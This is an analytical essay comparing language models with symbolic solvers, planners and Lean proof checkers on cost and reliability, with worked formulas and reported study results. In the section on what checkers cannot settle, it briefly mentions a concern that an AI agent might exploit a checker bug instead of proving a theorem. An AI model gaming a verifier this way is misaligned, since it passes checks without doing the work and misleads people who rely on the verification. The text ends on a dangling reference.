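A language model can also translate a problem for a symbolic solver instead of solving the problem itself. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) compared the two approaches on 300 questions from PrOntoQA, a generator of true-or-false logic questions. Each question needed one to three steps of reasoning. The statements contradicted everyday knowledge, and some were irrelevant. For example, a question might be whether Rex has feathers, given that every dog is a reptile, every reptile has feathers and Rex is a dog.

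Three small models, each with 10 to 14 billion parameters, rewrote each question as facts, rules and a query. An ordinary program then converted these into input for Z3, a solver that extends SAT methods to arithmetic and some first-order logic. In most tests, Z3 checked both the query and its negation. If the two checks gave the same result, the translation had to be wrong, and the model tried to repair it.

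McGinness and Baumgartner counted operations for the models whose designs are public. The ranges in the table cover different prompts.

| System | Operations per question (trillions) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 173–763 | 73.3–98.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 148–207 | 91.7–97% |
| Phi-4 14B with Z3 | 36–53 | 99.3–100% |
| Gemma 3 12B with Z3 | 28–42 | 99.3–100% |
| Falcon 3 10B with Z3 | 26–38 | 98.3–99.7% |

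They estimated that the small models with Z3 needed about 20% as much computation as DeepSeek R1. Most of this saving came from the models' smaller size, not from shorter answers. With three examples in its prompt, Gemma processed about 1,900 tokens per question, almost as many as DeepSeek did with its simplest prompt. But DeepSeek uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and Gemma uses only 12 billion. Giving Gemma one example instead of three removed another third of the operations and barely affected its accuracy.

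The Z3 solver spent only 1 to 10 milliseconds on each question, so nearly all the computation went into translating English into logic. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were also nearly perfect without a solver, but their operations could not be counted because the companies do not publish their designs. On questions this easy, the case for Z3 therefore rests more on saving computation than on improving accuracy. McGinness and Baumgartner call the questions toy problems and suggest testing the method on much harder ones.

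### A robot that plays Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of controller for a simulated robot arm playing Towers of Hanoi with blocks. One was π₀, a *vision-language-action model*, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned one version to play from the single instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". A second version received a correct plan, one step at a time. The other controller was neuro-symbolic. A conventional planner chose the moves, and small neural networks located the blocks and carried out each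 move.

| | π₀, one instruction | π₀, given a plan | Neuro-symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Success on a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

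Training the neuro-symbolic system took about an eightieth of the energy that training π₀ did. In use, the first version of π₀ needed almost ten times as much energy as the neuro-symbolic system per attempt at the three-block game. Since it succeeded only a third of the time, it used about 23 kilojoules per completed game, about 27 times the neuro-symbolic system's 0.87 kilojoules.

The neuro-symbolic system learned the rules from 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of them a complete game, while π₀ had 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games. But people had labelled how the situations in the neuro-symbolic system's demonstrations were connected, and the researchers had already divided the problem into a symbolic plan and separate movement skills. π₀ had to learn both the rules and the movements from examples. The training figures for π₀ also cover only fine-tuning, not the much larger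 training run that produced the original model.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus treats the study as further evidence that large neural models cannot generalise on this puzzle. The study is fairly weak evidence about planning, however, because Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π₀'s failures with three blocks to inaccurate movements, such as missed grasps, and the version that received correct plans did even worse. When they separately asked GPT-5 to plan from pictures, 84% of its plans were optimal and the rest were invalid. Marcus also points out that the Tufts system is purpose-built, so its results do not show what a general neuro-symbolic system could do.

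*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a somewhat more general system for household tasks. A vision-language model explores a simulated home and records where things are. A language model then plans, but formal rules prevent it from writing any action that is impossible in the current situation, and a tree search compares the remaining options. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the system scored 32 percentage points higher on one benchmark and 63 higher on a second than a 27-billion-parameter model that acted directly from images. It used as little as a quarter of the tokens that a model reasoning at length used. On the second benchmark, the system solved more than 95% of tasks with both the rules and the search, but under a third with only one of them. People still had to supply the rules, as with any PDDL planner.

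### How errors add up

The robot results illustrate a general problem with long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole attempt, then s steps succeed with probability

pˢ

A three-block game takes seven moves. With an 87% success rate per move, π₀ should finish 0.87⁷ ≈ 38% of games, and it finished 34%. The neuro-symbolic system should finish 0.99⁷ ≈ 93%, and it finished 95%. For four blocks, which take 15 moves, the same calculation predicts 86% for the neuro-symbolic system and 12% for π₀. The neuro-symbolic system finished 78%, and π₀ finished none. π₀ had not seen four-block games in training and mostly repeated the movements for three blocks, so its success rate per move had also fallen.

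With a 1% error rate per step, a task with 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. The table shows the formula's results for larger versions of the puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% error | 0.01% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | about 10⁻⁴⁴% |

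For an even chance of making a million moves without a mistake, the error rate has to be below about one in 1.4 million.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and uncorrected, so it applies poorly to long Lean proofs, where a model can correct its mistakes as it goes.

### Apple's test and its critics

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers asked reasoning models to write out every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi and several other puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models usually succeeded with five or six disks, began to fail at seven or eight, and almost never succeeded with more. The researchers argued that the models had not simply run out of space. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten.

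The models seem to have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles. A constant error rate does not fit these results well. At one mistake in every 40 moves, the models would have had only a 46% chance of finishing the five-disk puzzle, which they usually solved.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated some of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning models used fewer tokens on the largest puzzles, and the paper suggests that they stopped early when a full answer looked impractical. Splitting the puzzle into smaller parts did not remove the difficulty at around eight disks. The paper also found that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

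*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised a different objection. The Tower of Hanoi has a very long solution, but each move is easy to work out, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how much reasoning the puzzle requires. It reports that several of the same models, asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Marcus writes that an AI system generated this critique, that it contained many errors and that it began as a joke. Its preliminary test therefore deserves little weight by itself, but the objection does not depend on it. A correct program is only five lines long:

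```
def move(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print(start, goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the program moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the goal, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it. The program is always correct, and an ordinary computer prints all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks within seconds. If a language model used ten tokens per move, it would need about 330,000 tokens to write out the 15-disk solution, at least 66 times as many as it would need to write the program.

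Apple's results show that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a simple procedure hundreds of times in a row, but they are much weaker evidence that the models did not understand it.

### A million moves by voting

Later in 2025, a system built from language models did make all the moves for 20 disks without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the work so that each call to the model made a single move. The model received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Dividing the work this way was enough to keep the error rate steady as the number of disks grew, which suggests that Apple's models failed on larger puzzles because the task was longer, not because individual moves became harder.

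To remove the remaining errors, the system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, the vote picks the correct move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, a wrong move wins about once in 100 million votes, so the method solves the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷.

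The expected cost is approximately

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

where c is the cost of one call and s is the number of steps. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of s, so a task with a thousand times as many steps costs only somewhat more than a thousand times as much.

| Accuracy per call (p) | Lead needed (k) | Average calls per move | Chance of solving all 20 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 98% |
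| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 99% |
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |

The formula also shows why each call should make only one move. If a call makes m moves, complete answers rarely match, and the cost rises by a further factor of 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy per move, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would make the solution about 23,000 times as expensive.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and required a lead of three votes. They estimated that it was much cheaper here than the stronger reasoning models they considered, because each move was easy. Errors were not fully independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were wrong more often and tended to be wrong on the same moves.

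Voting makes a long calculation reliable, but it is very inefficient here. If each call processed 500 tokens with a 10-billion-parameter model, three calls for each of a million moves would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The five-line program might take a billion, or a thirty-billionth as many. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, and chose it because they could check every step. Voting could be useful for long tasks that nobody knows how to program, but those tasks may not divide into steps this small, and the model would also have to find the strategy.

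### Language models on SAT formulas

Random SAT formulas are a harder test of search, because no short routine solves them all. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on 3-SAT. Their first formulas had 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable, a range that includes the ratio where random formulas are hardest for solvers. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time, so they looked accurate at low ratios, where nearly every formula is satisfiable, and were almost always wrong at high ones. Only GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" steadily less often as the ratio rose, but the decline was much more gradual than the actual drop in the share of satisfiable formulas.

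Zhang and colleagues then made the test harder to pass by guessing. They paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable version made by a small change, such as reversing one item or deleting a clause. A model scored only if it judged both correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gets 50% of individual formulas right but scores zero on pairs, and random guessing scores 25% on pairs.

On 3-SAT problems, GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, where only about 20% of its runs finished before a time limit. Models without reasoning training mostly scored below 20% with 25 variables. A conventional solver handles formulas of either size in a fraction of a second. GPT-5 did much better on 2-SAT, which has two items per clause and can be solved in polynomial time, and its scores stayed high at 50 variables. Its difficulty with 3-SAT therefore seems to come from the search rather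 than from reading a long list of clauses.

Formulas that are hard for solvers are not necessarily the ones that language models get wrong. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) compares two families of unsatisfiable formulas based on networks. Each link is a variable, and each node requires either an odd or an even number of its links to be true. Since every link belongs to two nodes, the requirements contradict each other whenever an odd number of nodes require an odd number of true links. Resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove the contradiction for well-connected networks, but only polynomially many for ladder-shaped networks.

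With about 60 variables, a solver ran into a median of 5,550 contradictions on the well-connected networks and 117 on the ladders. The language models' accuracy did not follow this pattern. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 were 20 and 17 percentage points more accurate on the ladders, respectively, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. The average difference across the three models was under two points.

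The wording had a much larger effect on Llama 3.3. The model correctly classified the standard versions of five pigeonhole formulas as unsatisfiable, but its accuracy fell from 100% to about 7% after Verma renumbered the variables and shuffled the clauses, which does not change the logic. The model may have recognised the usual form of a famous problem without working through it.

All three models in Verma's main comparison are weaker than GPT-5, which stronger models have since replaced, so neither study shows what current models can solve without tools. Longer reasoning should extend the range of problems they can solve. But a model that searches in text uses billions of operations for every token it writes, while a solver checks millions of clauses per second on one processor core. For problems already written as SAT formulas, the solver needs far less computation.

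### What the comparisons leave out

Most of these comparisons start after someone has written the problem in a formal language. Corrêa and colleagues gave the models PDDL files, which suits planners and doesn't measure a model's ability to work from an ordinary description. Zhang and colleagues compare preparing a problem for a SAT solver to building part of a compiler, because an engineer has to choose what to represent, check that the formula means what it should, and correct subtle mistakes.

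This work can cost more than the computation. Suppose a company pays an engineer $200 to describe its delivery problem in PDDL, after which a planner can produce each plan for almost nothing. If a language model produces equally good plans for $0.50 each, the planner becomes cheaper overall after about 400 plans, but the model is cheaper for a company that needs only ten. In the Tufts study, the extra energy for fine-tuning π₀ was about 19 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $3 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Labelling the demonstrations for the neuro-symbolic system could easily have cost more than that in wages.

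A planner's energy use also depends partly on the skill of the person who wrote its formal description. Georgievski and colleagues added one unused parameter to every action in their planning domains. The tasks and their solutions stayed the same, but energy use rose in nearly every test, in some cases more than twelvefold. On block-stacking tasks, one planner's use rose from 43 to 487 joules per run.

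The systems also differ in how many kinds of problem they can handle. The Tufts system can stack blocks in a simulator. LAMA can attempt any task in the part of PDDL it supports, but it cannot read an email that describes one. Gemini can read the email, attempt the task, and answer questions about the plan. A test on one kind of problem counts the computation that a general model's parameters require, but does not measure the other tasks those parameters make possible.

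The per-task figures exclude any share of the original training, though this share can be small for a widely used model. Fine-tuning for one task is not shared with other users. Fine-tuning π₀ used as much energy as about 8,600 of its three-block attempts, and the resulting model could not play with four blocks.

Several of these studies did not let the models use tools. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do by itself, but few people who need a plan or a satisfying assignment would impose the same rule. A model that can run programs could start all three of Corrêa and colleagues' planners with a few short commands. It would then solve at least 253 of the 360 tasks, more than any model or planner solved alone, using a few hundred tokens per task plus the planners' running time.

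## Finding an answer and checking it: dividing the work

In the planning tests, a separate program checked every plan a language model wrote, so a wrong plan wasted some computation but never counted as a solution. Many systems that combine learned models with symbolic reasoning work this way. A *generator* proposes answers, which may often be wrong, and a *checker* accepts only those that pass a test.

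Suppose a program has to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051. If it tries dividing by each prime number in turn, it succeeds on the 23rd attempt, with 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, however the program found it. Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP allows a similarly quick check.

A faulty generator is therefore safe to use, though it may be slow. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) describes a theorem prover whose early version had a bug that made it keep useless equations of the form s = s. These crowded out the useful ones, and the prover failed to find one proof in 810 seconds. After the bug was fixed, it found the proof in 0.6 seconds. The bug could not have led to a false result, because Lean checked every proof.

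### The cost of a verified answer

Let g be the cost of generating one candidate, c the cost of checking it and p the probability that it is correct. The first attempt costs g + c. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the program is back where it started. The expected total cost E is therefore

E = (g + c) + (1 − p)E

which gives

E = (g + c) / p

If generating a candidate answer costs $0.50, checking it costs $0.01 and one candidate in five is correct, a verified answer costs $2.55 on average. When checks are this cheap, a model that costs a tenth as much per attempt is the better choice unless its success rate is also about ten times lower.

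*Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of proving 52 lemmas in Lean with seven language models, each of which made one attempt at each lemma. The models solved between 45 and 52 of them. The cost per solved lemma, including failed attempts, ranged from $0.041 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved 47, to $0.526 for Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 49.

As with repeated sampling, an average p is misleading when problems differ in difficulty. In the earlier example, where p was 0.1 for half the problems and 0.001 for the rest, problems take 505 attempts on average, while a calculation from the average p gives only 20. If the model cannot solve a problem, it could keep trying forever, so developers limit the number of attempts, and the money spent on problems still unsolved at the limit produces no answer.

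Reported costs often leave out these failures. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI reported a cost of less than $2,000 for each of ten proofs but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. According to *Who verifies the verifier?*, a Google DeepMind system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is the cost per problem attempted, each solution cost about 39 times as much.

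When answers cannot be checked, a developer pays g for an answer that is right with probability p, and generating more answers does not show which one to trust. The cost of mistakes then matters more than the cost of computation. If a $0.50 answer is right 95% of the time and a wrong one does $100 of damage, the expected cost is $5.50. With a one-cent check that catches every wrong answer, the developer could generate answers until one passes, at an expected cost of about $0.54.

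People can check answers, but this takes a lot of their time. Asher and colleagues cite a study in which 68.5% of 200 solutions that a Gemini system proposed for Erdős problems were fundamentally flawed. A mathematician would have to read more than three of these solutions, on average, to find one without a fundamental flaw.

An unreliable checker can be almost as bad as none. If it accepts a fraction f of wrong candidates and all correct ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

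p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a checker accepts every correct candidate and 1% of incorrect ones. If half the candidates are correct, 99% of those it accepts will be correct, but if only one in a thousand is correct, that share falls to 9%. Hard problems, for which few candidates are correct, therefore need a much more reliable checker than easy ones.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Two proofs from 2026 show how the work can be divided on very hard problems. In September, an unreleased OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

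OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations could break down and others to prove that they could not, because nobody knew in advance which was true. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between the groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once.

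The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean and verify it. Most of that time probably also went to generation, because a model had to write the Lean proof before Lean could check it.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they attempted, including those they did not solve. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that these tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The 130 billion used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at that price, but the unreleased model the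 agents used may cost more or less to run.

### The Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the size of the exported proof as 61.6 gigabytes and reports how long two independent checkers took:

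| Checker | Processor threads | Time | Total thread-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| con-leche | 64 | 3 minutes 15 seconds | about 3.5 |
| nanoda | 80 | 27 minutes 42 seconds | about 37 |

These times do not include compiling the 175,187 files and exporting the proof. Lean's own kernel, which checks proofs, can use only one thread on the export. It was still running that evening, but by the next day it had accepted the proof too.

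The search took about six weeks, about 18,000 times as long as the con-leche check. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) dates Alpöge's timeline from 6 October to 16 November.

Alpöge did not disclose how much computation the search used. If a line of Lean takes ten tokens, writing the final version once would take about 170 million output tokens, and the failed attempts must have added to this. The pseudonymous blogger Grey Enlightenment guesses in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) that the proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation as the blogger's own project, which cost $1,300 in subscriptions and extra usage. This guess would suggest a cost of at least $1.3 million.

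Other results at least give a sense of scale:

| Result | Output tokens |
|---|---|
| Partial result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | 31 million |
| Lean version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | about 6 billion |
| Navier–Stokes proof | about 130 billion |
| Riemann hypothesis proof | not disclosed |

Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the partial result came from an Anthropic model that first tried 650 ideas without success. Anthropic reports that a team of agents took a little under two weeks to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, closely following Andrew Wiles's published proof. So even when the main ideas are known, writing a formal proof can take far more computation than checking one.

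### What a checker cannot settle

Checking time grows with the length of the proof. At the same speed, con-leche would need more than two days for a proof a thousand times as long. Even the shortest proof of some statements is exponentially long, so no checker can read it quickly. A short proof can still be slow to check if one of its steps requires a long calculation. Five of the Riemann files exceeded another checker's default limit for this reason, and passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

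Checkers can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief surge in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Running several independent checkers reduces this risk. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, reduces it further because it has a formal proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

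A more persistent problem is that a checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people intended. For example, the claim that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square is true but useless, because no such primes exist. Asher and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a Lean version of a geometry proof. One proposition assumed that a certain set of tubes exactly filled a plank, which can never happen. An agent proved the proposition, and Lean accepted the proof.

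Such mistakes are common. Asher and colleagues cite a study of 227 university-level mathematics statements, in which the share of one agent's translations that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share judged faithful. Another study revised miniF2F, a well-known set of competition problems, and found mismatches in more than half of the formal statements.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Mathlib already contained this statement, and experts had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same. People therefore had to understand only this short statement and the definitions it uses, and could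 leave the 17 million lines to the checkers.

### Translating for a solver

The small language models that translated simple logic questions for the solver Z3 used about a fifth as much computation as DeepSeek R1, and they used nearly all of it on translation. On a harder problem, the solver can account for most of the computation, because the length of the translation depends on the problem's description, while the solver's search can grow exponentially.

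The solver guarantees only that its answer is right for the problem it receives. Suppose a delivery company writes that each van takes three parcels, meaning at most three, and the model translates this as exactly three. If there are ten parcels, the solver correctly reports that the formal problem has no solution, even though four vans would be enough.

The cost formula applies here too, with p as the probability that the translation is faithful, but only if unfaithful translations can be detected. Asking for a plan and trying it out may reveal a mistake, and another model can compare the translation with the original. In the study of 227 statements, one test accepted a translation only if it compiled and two language models agreed that it was faithful. This test matched the majority of human judges in 91.5% of the cases they reviewed. The test is useful for finding mistakes but far less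 reliable than Lean's check of a proof.

A company can reduce the risk by having a person check the part of the translation it will reuse. PDDL, the planning language, normally puts the general rules in one file and each task in another. Someone can review the rules about vans and parcels once, and ordinary software can then write each day's task file from the list of orders.

### Writing a heuristic once

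A language model can also write a heuristic that a conventional planner uses many times. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write Python functions that estimate the number of steps to the goal. For each of eight planning domains, a model wrote 25 functions. The researchers tested them on small training tasks and kept the function that solved the most tasks. A search program then used that function on 90 larger tasks, always continuing from the position with the lowest estimate. In Blocksworld, the training tasks had up to 29 blocks and the test tasks up to 488.

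| Heuristic | Planner's language | Solved (of 720) |
|---|---|---|
| FF, a standard general heuristic | Python | 243 |
| Best of six general heuristics | C++ | 324 |
| Learned from training tasks with statistical methods | C++ | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

DeepSeek R1's functions solved the most tasks, even though they were written in Python, which runs much more slowly than C++. Their largest gain over the general heuristics came in Spanner, where they solved 70 of 90 tasks and each general heuristic solved 30. R1's Spanner function assigns each loose nut its own spanner, so it accounts for spanners being used up, which LAMA's heuristic did not do in the earlier tests. In Floortile, however, R1's functions solved only 4 tasks, while FF solved 10 in the same planner.

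R1's 200 functions cost $6.12 in total, or about three cents each. A method that called the model just once per task at the same price would cost more after 25 tasks in a domain. As with the computer-use programs described earlier, the initial cost is spread over every later run, and each run here uses only ordinary processor time.

Quality control also took little computation. About 8.5% of R1's functions crashed on every training task, as did 64.5% of those from a much smaller model. The selection step discarded these functions. A poor function that survives selection can slow the search or stop it from finishing in time, but it cannot produce an invalid plan, because the planner applies the rules for each action.

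That protection disappears if the model writes the rules. Corrêa and colleagues describe an earlier method in which a model wrote the code that lists the possible next positions and checks whether the goal has been reached. A mistake in that code can produce an invalid plan or exclude a valid one, so people had to correct it.

Heuristics written as code can also help with problems that are hard to express in PDDL. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes planning problems as Rust programs and has a language model write the heuristics. On many standard problems involving numerical quantities, this method matched the best specialised planners.

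In the tests described earlier, DeepSeek R1 wrote the plans itself in the same eight domains and solved 44% of the tasks. A planner using heuristics R1 had written solved 52%, but on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Newer models could probably write better heuristics.

### Trying cheap methods first

A *cascade* runs a series of methods in order and stops at the first verified answer. Suppose method A costs a and solves a share q of the problems, while method B costs b and solves a share r. If the two succeed independently, running A first costs a + (1 − q)b on average, and running B first costs b + (1 − r)a. A should go first when

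a / q < b / r

These ratios are again the computation per verified answer. A one-second method that solves 80% of problems should therefore run before a 100-second method that solves them all, which reduces the average time from 100 seconds to 21.

By this rule, Asher and colleagues should have tried DeepSeek V4 Flash first in their test. An attempt cost about $0.037 with Flash and $0.50 with Opus. Sending only Flash's five failures to Opus would have cost about $0.085 per lemma, roughly a sixth of the cost of using Opus for every lemma. The saving could be smaller because the lemmas Flash failed on may be harder than average, though three of the five failures were network timeouts.

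Ma and colleagues built a cascade for a competition in which programs must decide whether one equation implies another. The equations involve a single operation, written ∘, with no assumed rules. For example, x ∘ y = y ∘ x does not imply (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). One counterexample is the operation on 0 and 1 that gives 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The order of the inputs makes no difference, but (0 ∘ 0) ∘ 1 = 0 while 0 ∘ (0 ∘ 1) = 1. Programs must support a "yes" with a proof and a "no" with a counterexample, and Lean checks both.

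| Stage | Method | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple counterexamples | typically about a second |
| 2 | Direct proofs and a quick proof search | up to 14 seconds |
| 3 | Irregular counterexamples with 4 to 10 elements | 8 seconds |
| 4 | A longer search for counterexamples | 180 seconds |
| 5 | A longer proof search | 600 seconds |
| 6 | A language model | whatever time remains |

The cascade solved all 1,889 public problems without using the language model. It took an average of 5.2 seconds per problem, including Lean's checks, although a problem that went through all the symbolic stages could take more than 13 minutes.

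In an earlier version of the cascade, the language model, gpt-oss-120b, tried six problems that the symbolic stages could not solve. It solved none, at a total cost of $0.135. Ma and colleagues later solved all six by improving the symbolic stages. They caution that this was one model with one prompt on six problems, and the model is far weaker than the ones that produced the year's major proofs.

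Good results on public problems are also weak evidence that a program can solve harder ones. Ma and colleagues had used the public problems to improve their program, though it later solved all 200 problems in a new set designed to resemble the competition's final test. It solved none of 100 research-level problems. Any counterexample to these has to be infinite, so a search through finite candidates cannot find it. A cascade needs a more capable generator for such problems, which a stronger language model might provide.

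### Is symbolic reasoning only a response to limited computation?

If a learned model can generate the answers, symbolic reasoning may matter mainly for checking them. In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) argues more broadly that explicit symbolic reasoning became central to computer science because memory, data and processing power were scarce, not because intelligence requires it. Programmers had to use highly simplified models of the world, and reasoning made up for what those models left out. Sun expects computers to need less explicit reasoning as they become able to store and process richer models.

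Sun's main example is a traffic light. A human driver cannot predict the movements of every nearby car, so the light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green. Self-driving cars that share detailed information could decide directly whether it is safe to proceed. But pedestrians and regulators would still need simple signals and rules. Sun concludes that symbolic methods will increasingly serve as an interface between people and AI systems.

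The argument fits perception and everyday judgement well. Language models trained on text have acquired much of the common sense that Cyc's staff tried to write down. Learned models can even replace some explicit search, as in the transformer that plays chess without searching.

Sun's claim that reasoning compensates for omitted information applies less well to problems whose description leaves nothing out. A SAT formula or a Sokoban level contains everything that determines its answer. A solver has to search because the consequences take so long to work out, not because the description is too simple. Sun also writes that no amount of reasoning can recover information a model never represented. The two statements are consistent only if "omitted" means "not yet worked out", and a richer model of the world does not remove the need to work out consequences.

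Sun's claim that reasoning is a response to limited computation is right in a narrower sense. A machine with unlimited time could solve any SAT formula by trying all the assignments. But if P ≠ NP, SAT will remain hard as computers improve, so Sun's argument gives no reason to expect less reasoning on these problems. Establishing a claim about every whole number also takes a proof, however fast the computer is.

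Recent AI systems also use more explicit reasoning as they get more computation. Much of this reasoning is ordinary text, which Sun might not count as symbolic, but models also write programs and Lean proofs. Lean is partly an interface in Sun's sense, because it let mathematicians trust a Riemann proof that none of them had read. Lean's feedback also helps models find proofs, as in h1.
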